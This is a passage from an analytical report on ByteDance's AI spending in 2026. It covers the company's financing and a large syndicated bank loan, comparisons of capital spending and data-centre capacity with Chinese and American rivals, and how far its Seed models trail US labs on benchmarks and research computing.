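The estimate leaves out ByteDance's savings, which may be large. In May, Bloomberg reported that the company would fund much of the $70 billion from its 2025 profit. The estimate also leaves out share buybacks and advance payments to suppliers. Tencent's operating cash flow for the second quarter of 2026 included about 51 billion yuan of AI-related prepayments, nearly as much as its capital spending that quarter, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. If ByteDance also pays for chips in advance, its cash will fall before the spending is recorded as capex.

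ByteDance has raised some money by selling businesses it no longer considers central. In March 2026, Saudi Arabia's Savvy Games Group agreed to buy all of Moonton, the games company behind *Mobile Legends*, for more than $6 billion. 丁 describes the sale as part of a retreat from side businesses that began in 2023, when ByteDance spun off its car-information platform, Dongchedi. 丁 treats the $6 billion as money already recovered, but the March agreement doesn't show when Savvy paid. The $6 billion would cover about a quarter of the 160 billion yuan budget, or a month of spending at $70 billion a year. The sale raises money only once, and ByteDance gives up Moonton's future profits.

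### The September loan

ByteDance first approached banks for an offshore loan (one borrowed outside mainland China) of about $20 billion. Bloomberg reported the plan on 24 June in a story that Deccan Chronicle carried as *ByteDance Seeks $20 Billion In Its Largest-Ever Offshore Loan* (2026). By early September banks had offered more than $30 billion, and ByteDance increased the loan to $29.6 billion. Its previous offshore loan, in 2024, was $10.8 billion from about 20 lenders.

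ByteDance signed the loan with 28 banks in the week before 14 September, according to 香港商報's *字節跳動傳獲28家銀行逾2300億貸款* (2026) and 信報's *字節跳動2300億貸款據報獲28銀行參與*, which both relay Bloomberg. On 4 September, TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly lines up a $29.6 billion syndicated loan* (2026) had described the loan as unsigned, because the banks were still confirming how much each would lend. Three days later, Caixin's *ByteDance Gets $29.6 Billion Loan to Fuel AI Ambitions* (2026) cited a source close to ByteDance who said the company was finalising it.

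This is a syndicated loan, in which many banks lend under one agreement. Citigroup and JPMorgan coordinated it. Fifteen Chinese banks are lending $18.9 billion, or 64% of the loan, led by the state-controlled ICBC with $3 billion, Bank of China with $2.5 billion and China Construction Bank with $1.5 billion. HSBC and two other foreign banks are lending $1.5 billion each.

The interest rate is the Secured Overnight Financing Rate (SOFR) plus a fixed margin. SOFR measures the cost of borrowing dollars overnight against US government bonds, and it changes daily. The opening margin is 68 basis points (0.68 percentage points), compared with 85 on ByteDance's last offshore loan, according to *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia's second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026).

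The margin is 17 basis points lower, which saves about $50 million a year on $29.6 billion. That would buy roughly 2,500 H200s at the reported price, if ByteDance could get them, but it is a small saving for a loan this size. If SOFR were 4%, for example, total interest would be about $1.4 billion a year. A one-point rise in SOFR would add $296 million a year, almost six times what the lower margin saves.

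The margin is more interesting as a sign of what banks think of ByteDance. They accepted less interest on almost three times as much money. The loan is also unsecured, meaning ByteDance has pledged no assets or shares that the banks could seize if it failed to pay, according to Outlook Business' *ByteDance Secures $29.6 Bn Loan From Nearly 30 Banks for AI Expansion*, which relays a Reuters story. One of Reuters' sources called an unsecured loan of this size unusual. However, Asia's loan market had just had its weakest first half in 16 years, so banks were also short of large, safe borrowers.

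The loan runs for three years and can be extended to five at an adjusted margin. ByteDance therefore has to repay or refinance it by September 2029, or by September 2031 if the loan is extended. If servers bought with the money in late 2026 last five years, they would still have two years of depreciation left in September 2029.

The loan is officially for "general corporate purposes", which is broad enough to let ByteDance use some of the money to repay the 2024 loan. Reuters' sources said it was mainly for AI, and one said it would fund projects outside China. ByteDance has agreed to buy some of the capacity of several data centres being built in Southeast Asia, so it may spend part of the loan on rent.

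Borrowing dollars for projects abroad makes sense because ByteDance pays for most overseas computing in dollars, and China restricts how much money companies can move out of the country. Yuan loans are cheaper, though. The median interest rate on Tencent's long-term yuan loans was 2.8% in 2025, according to 虎嗅网.

### Is money a tighter limit than chips?

Rhodium Group, an American research firm, argues that limited funding, as well as the chip shortage, is holding back China's AI build-out. In a study published in September 2026, it forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will double in 2026 to 932 billion yuan ($139 billion), or 15–20% of the American level. Stan reports that revenue from Chinese companies' AI labs covers less than 8% of China's spending. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the study, told the New York Times that in the long run financing constraints "will be probably more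 decisive" than chips.

The argument is roughly that China's big internet companies pay for AI with income from shopping, games and adverts, which depends on Chinese households, who are spending cautiously while AI costs more every year. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had free cash flow (cash from the business minus capital spending) of 170 billion yuan in 2025 and minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. American companies had the same problem but filled the gap with long-term bonds. Chinese companies have relied on bank loans and share sales, and share sales work only while investors are keen. State funds mostly support chipmakers, not AI labs.

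It is unclear whether the 932 billion yuan total includes ByteDance. Rhodium describes its sample as 13 publicly traded firms, but one of the companies it names, Huawei, is private. ByteDance isn't among the 13. Yet Rhodium calls ByteDance's increased spending plan the largest contributor to the growth in 2026, which makes sense only if the total includes ByteDance.

Rhodium also seems to have used a figure well above 200 billion yuan. An increase from 150 billion to 200 billion would have added 50 billion to ByteDance's spending over the whole year, while Tencent's rose by about 34 billion in the June quarter alone, judging by the growth rate in Caixin's *Chinese Cloud Firms' AI Spending to Trail U.S. Peers* (2026). If Rhodium used the full $70 billion (469 billion yuan), the upper limit that unnamed people gave to Bloomberg, ByteDance makes up half of the Chinese total. In that case, if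 ByteDance spends only 200 billion, the total would drop to 663 billion and its growth from 103% to about 44%.

The 8% is also a bit misleading, because it compares one year's revenue with equipment that lasts several years. ByteDance's AI revenue of about $4 billion is 6% of $70 billion but 41% of the $9.8 billion yearly depreciation. Even 41% is low, since the revenue also has to cover electricity and staff.

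AI revenue also excludes any extra advertising income that AI brings in. 虎嗅网 puts Douyin's advertising income at more than 1 billion yuan a day, over a thousand times what the Doubao chatbot earns. If better recommendation models raised Douyin's advertising income by 1%, ByteDance would gain at least 10 million yuan a day, ten times the chatbot's income.

ByteDance earned about 134 billion yuan in six months without selling shares to the public, while China's independent labs depend on investors. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax raised 179 billion yuan in the first eight months of 2026, up from 9 billion in all of 2025, and they would struggle if that funding stopped. The STAR 50, an index of Chinese technology shares, had already fallen 43% between late July and November.

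The supply of chips seems to limit ByteDance's spending in 2026 more than money does. Its sources said in December 2025 that it would spend more if it could buy H200s freely, which suggests it isn't short of money. Nvidia and Huawei can't fill the orders it has placed, while banks offered to lend it more than it asked for. ByteDance took out the dollar loan in September for projects abroad, but two months later a new US rule made it much harder for data centres there to supply it with Nvidia chips.

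Caixin reports that the credit-rating agency Moody's considers Chinese technology companies less financially flexible and more dependent on debt than American ones. But *The AI Financial Fault Line* (Cytera, 2026) argues that China's way of paying for AI may survive a downturn better than America's. ByteDance fits the second view better for now, because it could cut its spending back to 200 billion yuan and pay for all of it from income.

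Wright's argument gets stronger from 2027. If ByteDance spent $100 billion a year, it would need about $53 billion of outside money annually unless its income grew, or almost two loans like September's. It would have to start repaying them within three to five years, while depreciation was rising. ByteDance is also exposed to weak consumer spending in China, which still provides roughly 70% of its revenue, although overseas revenue grew by nearly 50% in 2025, compared with about 20% at home. Banks that lent to ByteDance at low rates when it hardly needed the money may ask for better terms once it depends on them.

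## ByteDance's budget beside those of Chinese and US rivals

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion between them in 2026. ByteDance's original budget of $23 billion is 3% of that, and the $70 billion upper limit it later discussed is 9.5%. ByteDance and Alibaba are the two biggest spenders in China, but it isn't certain which spends more.

### What each company spends

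The 2026 figures for the American companies are forecasts they gave investors, which Fortune reported in October. The 2025 figures for the American companies and Tencent come from their own results. For Tencent and Baidu, the 2026 column covers only the June quarter. Those two companies and Alibaba together spent $20 billion that quarter, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

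| Company | 2025, billion dollars | Newest for 2026, billion dollars | What kind of figure the newest one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 21 to 25 | Over 30, with up to 70 under discussion | Unnamed sources (2025 too) |
| Alibaba | 17, for the four quarters to September | 17.6, for the June and September quarters | Actual |
| Tencent | 11 | About 8, for the June quarter | Estimate from its reported growth |
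| Baidu | – | About 2, for the June quarter | What is left of the $20 billion |
| Amazon | 131 | About 220 | Guidance |
| Alphabet | 91 | Up to 205 | Guidance |
| Microsoft | 118 | About 170 | Guidance |
| Meta | 72 | Up to 145 | Guidance |

The American companies' spending guidance keeps changing. In early September, 丁 put the four companies' total at $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. That included $190 billion for Microsoft and up to $190 billion for Alphabet. By October, Alphabet's upper figure was $205 billion and Microsoft's figure was $170 billion. Microsoft may not have cut its planned spending, because its financial year starts in July and the two figures may cover different twelve-month periods.

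ByteDance's share of the American total depends heavily on the years compared. When the budget was reported, SiliconANGLE compared the $23 billion planned for 2026 with the more than $300 billion that American companies had spent in 2025, which makes ByteDance's budget look like almost 8% of the total. The next table compares spending in matching years.

| ByteDance figure | Billion dollars | Share of the four American companies' total | Share of Meta's spending |
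|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 2025 spending (150 billion yuan) | 21 | 5% | 30% |
| First plan for 2026 | 23 | 3% | 16% |
| Raised plan for 2026 | 30 | 4% | 21% |
| Upper limit under discussion for 2026 | 70 | 9.5% | 48% |

Even after the increase in May, ByteDance's spending would shrink relative to that of the American companies. To keep its 2025 share, ByteDance would have to spend about $39 billion (260 billion yuan) in 2026.

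Meta is probably the fairest comparison, because it also depends on advertising in social apps and its 2025 revenue of $201 billion was about the same as ByteDance's. Meta put 36% of its revenue into capital spending that year, while ByteDance put in somewhere between 11% and 13%. If ByteDance did spend $70 billion in 2026, it would only match what Meta spent in 2025.

Chinese spending as a whole has kept up better with US spending. In November 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's top internet firms to invest more than $70 billion in 2026, or 15–20% of what their American counterparts would spend. Its forecasts for both countries turned out far too low. At the June quarter's pace, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would spend $80 billion in a year, and ByteDance would add $30–70 billion. Together, that is 15–20% of the American companies' $740 billion, the same ratio that Goldman Sachs forecast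 and Rhodium Group estimated.

### Alibaba's 380 billion yuan

In February 2025 Alibaba pledged to spend at least 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent on them in the previous ten years. That averages about 32 billion yuan a quarter.

Alibaba began at roughly that pace, reporting capital spending on AI and cloud of about 120 billion yuan for the four quarters to September 2025. That November, its managers said that the 380 billion yuan might be "on the low side" and that supply was short, according to a machine-written summary of the results call (MarketBeat, 2025).

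Alibaba's spending in 2026 far exceeded the original pace. It spent 67.8 billion yuan in the June quarter and 50.5 billion in the September quarter, according to 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Its spending in those six months was 31% of the three-year sum.

The September figure was 60% higher than a year earlier. Like ByteDance in May, Alibaba said it was adding capacity faster and chip components had become more expensive. It also bought more general-purpose processors for AI agents, and the timing of its purchases varied, as 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026) reports. The timing presumably helps explain why spending fell by a quarter from June to September while demand was still rising.

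On Alibaba's results call in November 2026, chief executive Eddie Wu said that new policies on computing power in various regions would affect the company's data-centre plans in China and abroad, and that it might lower both its long-term building targets and its total investment. Wu still expects spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028, and cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

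Alibaba had free cash flow of minus 44.7 billion yuan in the June quarter and ended the quarter with 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments, according to its *2026年六月底止季度业绩公告* (2026). At that rate the money would last until about the end of 2028, but Wu expects spending to rise before then. In August Alibaba sold new shares for HK$80 billion, roughly the cost of one quarter like June's.

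SemiAnalysis calls ByteDance the largest spender in China, but ByteDance's raised plan of 200 billion yuan works out to 50 billion a quarter, less than the 59 billion Alibaba averaged over those two quarters. If SemiAnalysis is right, either ByteDance is spending well above 200 billion yuan a year or SemiAnalysis is counting something besides capital spending, such as rent.

### Tencent's unspent money

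Tencent is the best example of a Chinese company that had the money and couldn't spend all of it. In March 2025 it told investors that capital spending would be a low-teens percentage of revenue that year. In the September quarter it spent only 13 billion yuan, 24% less than a year earlier, and its managers said full-year spending would be below the guidance. They blamed the supply of AI chips and said their plans for AI hadn't changed. Tencent spent about 79 billion yuan over the full year, between 10% and 11% of revenue.

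Nvidia's H20 chips were hard to get, so Tencent prioritized its own products when allocating the chips it had. That left its cloud business with fewer chips to rent out, which slowed its growth.

The shortage seems to have postponed much of the spending. In the June quarter of 2026, Tencent spent about 53 billion yuan, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Supply could tighten again. Tencent and Alibaba both warned in November that the new US restrictions would slow their AI growth, Stan reports.

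ByteDance faces the same shortage, so it could also spend less than it budgeted. Outsiders would have trouble noticing a shortfall like the one Tencent had to publish, because ByteDance publishes no spending figures.

### Why the totals don't match up

Differences between companies' financial years are the easiest problem to fix. Microsoft spent $88 billion in its financial year to June 2025 but $118 billion in calendar 2025, so using the first figure would understate its calendar-year spending by a quarter. Alibaba's financial year starts in April, so July to September 2026 is the second quarter of its 2027 financial year.

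Leases also make these budgets harder to compare. Microsoft's figure includes long leases that accounting rules treat like purchases, while Amazon's covers only cash spent on property and equipment. ByteDance rents nearly all its data-centre space in China. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu mix rented and owned buildings, and Huawei builds almost everything it uses in the country, according to 鞭牛士. ByteDance can therefore put more of each yuan of capital spending into equipment than a company that also has to construct its data centres.

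Computing equipment makes up 68% of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's typical American campus. At that ratio, if ByteDance spent its whole $30 billion on equipment for rented buildings, a company that owned its buildings would need about $44 billion for the same result, and ByteDance's budget would be equivalent to 6% of the American total instead of 4%. This is an upper limit, because ByteDance builds a little for itself, including a $614 million AI data centre in Datong, west of Beijing, and the American companies rent some of their space.

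Amazon's $220 billion also covers warehouses and delivery equipment, which have little to do with AI. Amazon's guidance doesn't list that spending separately, but excluding it would barely change the comparison. If it made up a fifth of Amazon's total, the American total would fall to $696 billion, and $70 billion would be 10% of that instead of 9.5%.

Prices also differ. Everlyn and colleagues write that Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under a year, at unit costs the West can't match. But Chinese companies get less for their money on AI chips. By the earlier estimate, Huawei's Ascend 950DT provides 61% as much computing power per yuan as an H200 bought at its official price.

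Cheaper buildings don't make up for this. If the building and power equipment, which account for 32% of the American campus's cost, cost half as much in China, but all the computing equipment costs 64% more for the same work (the inverse of the 61% figure), the Chinese site costs about 28% more than the American one. This assumes the American company buys H200s, even though it can buy Blackwells.

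### A fifth of China's data centres

Comparing electrical capacity avoids some of these problems, because a megawatt is the same in both countries and it doesn't matter who owns the building. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2026 that ByteDance occupies roughly a fifth of the data-centre capacity delivered in China. The country has just over 24 gigawatts, so ByteDance would have about 4.8 gigawatts.

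SemiAnalysis tracks more than 1,000 sites run by over 60 operators, recording when each building came into use and, where possible, who the tenant is. For the leading operators, it also uses their mix of customers to divide up the space, so part of ByteDance's fifth is an estimate. SemiAnalysis sells the building-level data, and most outsiders can't check which buildings it has assigned to ByteDance.

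The national total is also uncertain. Everlyn and colleagues say that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Goldman Sachs expected China to reach 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which was more than SemiAnalysis counted nine months later. A fifth of Goldman's total would be 6 gigawatts.

The estimate can't show how much of ByteDance's space holds AI chips, because servers that store and send out Douyin videos use power too. The reported budgets give a rough upper limit. ByteDance's capital spending for 2024 and 2025 and its raised plan for 2026 total 430 billion yuan, or about $63 billion. At about $26 billion for the computing equipment in a gigawatt (68% of $38 billion), that would buy 2.4 gigawatts of AI servers, half of what ByteDance occupies. Unless ByteDance has spent far more than reported, or its AI servers cost much less per watt than American ones, the real amount must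 be lower, since some of the money goes to ordinary servers and equipment abroad.

The same caution applies to comparisons between countries. SemiAnalysis puts American capacity at 56 gigawatts at the end of 2026, 2.3 times China's, a much smaller gap than in spending. A gigawatt of older or ordinary servers costs far less than a gigawatt of AI chips, and American companies are buying many more AI chips.

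China has about 20 more gigawatts of data center capacity with delivery dates, and another 30 or so that developers have only announced. If developers built all of it, the country would have around 74 gigawatts. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) forecasts that the United States will have 118 gigawatts by 2030.

ByteDance is the customer for some of the Chinese projects. It signed for 500 megawatts with the operator VNET earlier in 2026 and was in talks in September about adding 5 to 6 gigawatts in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia, according to 鞭牛士. That would more than double its space in China. Filling 5 gigawatts with AI equipment at American prices would cost about $130 billion, more than four times the raised budget, so the site would probably take many years to fill.

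SemiAnalysis also expects the data center capacity that big Chinese internet companies lease abroad to double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts. The forecast came two months before the US remote access rule and excludes the hundreds of thousands of chips those companies rent from Western cloud providers.

### Two sites in Inner Mongolia

Epoch AI estimates the computing power of individual data centres. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) found that Huawei's campus in Horinger has about 7% as much computing power as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

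Cottier and Bye started from satellite photographs. AI servers give off a lot of heat, so the number, type and size of a building's cooling units show roughly how much power the machines inside can draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of equipment. Cottier and Bye checked each building for signs that it was running, such as water vapour above a cooling tower or the blurred colours of a spinning fan. They found such signs at three.

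Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* then assumes that the racks are about 76% full, the rate reported for the area, which leaves 170 megawatts in the three working buildings. It uses Huawei's estimated chip sales, allowing four months for delivery and installation, to estimate that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these are equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s. The 90% range is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's total.

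Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, so the site is not direct evidence of ByteDance's capacity, but it is an example of what a company can build in China with Chinese chips.

ByteDance may own and use the chips at another site in Epoch AI's directory, though Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* marks both roles as "speculative". The campus is one of only two in China that Cottier and Bye think likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. The table compares the sites with a typical American campus, using Van Nieuwerburgh's figures and Epoch AI's estimate that one of the American campus's Blackwell chips equals 2.5 H100s.

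| Site | Computing power, in H100s | Power, megawatts | Cost, billion dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | 6.4 |
| VNET Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 | 8.4 |
| Typical American campus | 211,000 | 200 | 8.2 |
| Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million | – | – |

The American campus has 70% more computing power than Ulanqab for about the same electrical capacity and cost. The cost comparison is less reliable than the electrical one, because Epoch AI's estimates for both Chinese sites come to $38 billion a gigawatt, the same as in its model of an American data centre. They don't seem to allow for cheaper Chinese buildings or different chip prices.

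If the Ulanqab chips belong to ByteDance, its biggest known site in China has about 11% of the computing power of Colossus 2. This gap matters most for training, which needs many chips in one place. It is a much weaker guide to ByteDance's total computing power, because the site's 221 megawatts are under 5% of the space SemiAnalysis thinks the company occupies. Epoch AI expects the campus to reach 700 megawatts and the equivalent of 388,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2027, at a total cost of $26.5 billion, which is more than ByteDance's original budget for 2026.

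There is good reason to doubt the link, or at least the type of chip. Epoch AI thinks the campus uses Huawei's Ascend 910C and has been at its present size since December 2025, which would take about 160,000 chips. Yet ByteDance reportedly bought almost no Ascends in 2025, and Huawei had trouble selling the 910C to big internet companies. Either someone else owns the chips, ByteDance bought far more from Huawei than the press reported, or the buildings contain different chips. If they contain Nvidia's H20, which has a fifth of the 910C's processing performance, the site's computing power is probably well below Epoch AI's estimate.

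## Whether the spending narrows the gap with US AI companies

Zhu Wenjia, a ByteDance Seed executive who helps run the later stages of model training, said in a speech published on 5 December 2026 that the company wasn't at the front of this wave of AI and was still a fair distance behind the leading American labs, according to 财联社's *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (2026).

The size of the gap depends on the measure. ByteDance seems to trail US AI companies by months in model quality, as judged by test results, and by much larger proportions in research computing (the chips left for experiments and training after users have been served) and AI revenue (what customers pay for the models). Its 2026 spending will take time to have any effect, since chips that arrive in the autumn can't improve a model released in June.

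### The language models

Seed released two generations of its main language model in the first half of 2026, Seed2.0 in February and Seed2.1 on 23 June. Volcano Engine sells Seed2.1 as Doubao 2.1.

ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) acknowledges "considerable gaps" with Anthropic's Claude in coding and obvious gaps with Google's Gemini in less common knowledge. Ordinary users liked the model better than those gaps suggest. ByteDance Seed's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* reports that on 16 February the model ranked sixth for text and third for images on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

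ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1* gives the company's own test results for the June model. A selection:

| Test | What it covers | Seed2.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGPQA | Specialist knowledge | 70.8 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 76.6 |
| BeyondAIME | Mathematics | 87.0 | 79.0 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Working from a command line | 71.0 | 71.7 | 73.8 | 70.7 |
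| NL2Repo-Bench | Writing a whole program | 47.0 | 58.2 | 45.1 | 33.4 |
| SWE-Atlas | Debugging | 35.2 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 23.6 |
| xDailyBench | Office work | 61.0 | 69.0 | 73.0 | 35.2 |
| BabyVision | Visual perception | 73.7 | 22.2 | 55.9 | 54.4 |

Seed2.1 Pro is close to its American rivals in most of these tests and well ahead in visual perception. But ByteDance chose the tests and the rivals, and it left out Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two weeks earlier. A preview version did less well in an outside ranking, coming eighth for web-page coding on Code Arena with 1,539 points, according to ByteDance Seed's *Seed2.1 Officially Released* (2026). ByteDance updated the Pro model on 15 September, according to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), so the June scores may slightly understate its current performance.

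The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its Intelligence Index on 27 October. It combines nine tests and gives equal weight to office work, coding, science and general ability. The older scores in this table come from Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), published four days earlier.

| Model | Older version of the index | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
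| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came later. Doubao 2.1 Pro seems to have had no published score on the new index by early December, and Artificial Analysis' *Doubao Seed Code* lists an older ByteDance coding model without a score. Outsiders therefore know much more about Moonshot's Kimi than about ByteDance's best model.

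Kimi's results are still a reason for caution about ByteDance's. Within a week, the best Chinese score fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12 points behind, because the tests changed. Tests with private questions or answers, which developers can't train on even by accident, now carry 60% of the weight, and tasks for agents count for more. Either change could have lowered Kimi's score, and a model that ByteDance has measured mostly on public tests could drop too.

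The models' ranking also varies a lot from test to test. FrontierCode 2.0, one of the nine, has 132 tasks from real software projects, whose maintainers decide whether they would accept the model's changes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on it, ahead of Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7%, according to 杨 (2026) in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. But DeepSeek's model scored only 32 on the full index, below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at 36.

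### Video

ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, is probably much closer to the front. In June ByteDance said that Seedance 2.5's 30-second clips were the longest any model could make in one go, and that users could guide a video with up to 50 reference files, according to 证券时报. Seedance 3.0 is reportedly due in late December (TechNode, *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December*, 2026).

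Clip length and the number of reference files don't measure video quality, though. Sales are better evidence, because almost half of Seedance's business comes from abroad, where customers can easily buy American video models instead.

ByteDance also reports strong results in understanding video. Seed2.1 Pro scored 79.5 on TOMATO, a test of how well a model follows motion, compared with 60.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 71.9 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. ByteDance runs Douyin and TikTok, so it has good reasons to develop this skill and plenty of video to learn from. But understanding video is a separate skill from coding, so these results are little evidence of whether ByteDance can catch up in coding.

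### How many months behind

A lag in months turns a difference in scores into a difference in dates. The analyst takes the day a model came out and looks for the first day on which a leading model had already reached the same score:

lag = follower's release date − date the leaders first reached that score

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for open-weight models, which anyone can download, using another Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, and Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, because the lag grows by a day every day until the follower releases a better model. Claude Fable 5.2 led that day with 368.

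The lag would be only 52 days if the calculation used 23 October, the date Moonshot began selling access to Kimi. The calculation also includes only public models, and American labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

| Who estimated it | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro with the best closed models | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
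| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, on its own index | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on nine public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight models on eight private tests | 8–10 months |

Epoch AI's earlier average was 3 months, so the gap on its index may have widened slightly. The Mozilla estimate comes from the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong forum post, and show the same drop on private tests as Kimi's scores did in October.

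Readers of the LessWrong post also discussed which models to compare with DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026. It trails by five months if compared with Gemini 3 Pro and other models from November 2025, and by eight or nine months if compared with the older Grok 4 or GPT-5 Pro. SemiAnalysis also notes that tests become too easy, so it uses different tests for each period and sets the best result in each to 100. By that method, DeepSeek V3 had practically caught up with GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

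None of these estimates is for ByteDance, whose best models are closed. The June scores and the release dates in Epoch AI's data give a minimum for its lag. Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February, beat Seed2.1 Pro in specialist knowledge and mathematics, so ByteDance was at least four months behind in those areas. It was at least two months behind in debugging, office work and writing whole programs, where Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, beat Seed2.1. The actual lags may be longer, because earlier models that ByteDance left out may have reached the same scores. In visual perception, ByteDance did not trail the rivals it chose.

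The best guess is that ByteDance's language models trail US models by about as much as Chinese models generally do, which is four months on public tests and perhaps twice that on private ones.

### Computing power for research

ByteDance doesn't publish how much computing power Seed has, but it is possible to compare training runs. Epoch AI estimates how many operations it took to train some well-known models, and marks its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

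| Model | Released | Training, trillion trillion operations | Epoch AI's capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 500 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148.2 |

If the earlier guesses about its size and training data are right, the 10-trillion-parameter model that ByteDance is reportedly training would take about 90 trillion trillion operations to train. That is about 15 times as many as Kimi K2.5 took and more than GPT-5, but less than a fifth as many as Grok 4. If ByteDance finishes the model, the spending will have paid for a training run as large as those American labs reached in 2025. TechNode reported in August that ByteDance's plan for a model of more than 5 trillion parameters was still at an early stage, so any benefit may not show until 2027.

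Producing training data also takes computing power. Zhu cited an industry guess that the American labs now train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times what Chinese companies use, and that at least half of those tokens are synthetic, meaning other models wrote them. To get 100 trillion good tokens, a lab may have to generate 1,000 trillion and discard the rest.

On the same assumptions as the earlier estimate for Doubao's traffic, a model with 30 billion active parameters would need about 26,000 H200s for three months to generate that much text. A model with 300 billion would need about 257,000, far more than the 39,000 estimated earlier for the final training run. Generating text uses chips inefficiently, so the true numbers are probably higher.

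### Serving users or training the next model

A chip that answers Doubao's users all day isn't available for research, and serving users can take up a surprisingly large share of a bigger budget. For example, if ByteDance had the equivalent of 600,000 H200s (an illustrative number), processing 180 trillion tokens a day would occupy 417,000 of them, based on the earlier estimate.

| Case | All chips | Chips serving users | Chips left for research |
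|---|---|---|---|
| 180 trillion tokens a day | 600,000 | 417,000 | 183,000 |
| 300 trillion tokens a day, half as many chips again | 900,000 | 695,000 | 205,000 |
| The same, with a third less computing per token | 900,000 | 463,000 | 437,000 |

In the second case, ByteDance buys 50% more chips, but the computing available for research grows only 12%. In the third, each answer takes less computing, which more than doubles the amount left for research. Tuning Doubao's models therefore helps Seed about as much as a new shipment of chips.

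There is little evidence on how ByteDance actually splits the spending. The disputed 2025 budget reported by the Financial Times allocated slightly over half of the total to training abroad. In August 2026 Seed, the research division, created four departments: one for training data, one called Horizon RL, and two for adapting models to Doubao and other products. This shows that products matter a great deal inside the division, but not which teams get the chips.

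Training models and serving users don't always compete for the same chips. Beijing has steered companies towards Chinese chips for inference, so rising chatbot traffic may mostly take up chips that would be poor at training. Generating synthetic data is also inference, so ByteDance could do it on Huawei's chips, or at night on machines that serve users during the day.

Users also provide data. Nathan Lambert's *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, published on Interconnects, suggests that closed labs may pull ahead by training models directly on user feedback. ByteDance has plenty of users, but perhaps not the kind whose feedback would help most. The Seed2.0 card shows that among business customers who agreed to share their data, coding was a small part of use, well behind processing documents and other unstructured information. Zhu said that the American labs get more high-value data from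 their users. Adding another 100 million Doubao chat users won't do much to change that.

### Does computing power decide the race?

The case for computing power is partly that it allows larger models. Zhu argued that small models can be good at everyday tasks but soon reach a limit on unusual ones, while a larger model learns rare, valuable patterns from its training data. That is why ByteDance hasn't bought stakes in other developers of general-purpose models and wants to put its limited resources into a bigger model of its own. Stan reports that DeepSeek's founder has said his company can't afford to train the largest models. ByteDance probably can, if it can get the chips.

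More chips also allow more experiments, and a lab that can try more ideas at once will usually find a good one sooner. AI may strengthen this advantage, because if agents can do useful research, the lab with the most chips can run the most of them. ByteDance says Seed2.1 already works as an agent on its own development, writing training data, improving training software and testing methods from new research papers. Some of these jobs run for dozens of days. ByteDance hasn't said how much this speeds up its research.

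The opposing argument is that a lab can get much more out of each chip, and Epoch AI's figures support it. Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with less than a tenth of the training computation. DeepSeek-V3.2 almost matched Grok 4 with under 1% of the training computation. The scores' margins of error are several points wide, but they can't account for a hundredfold difference in computing.

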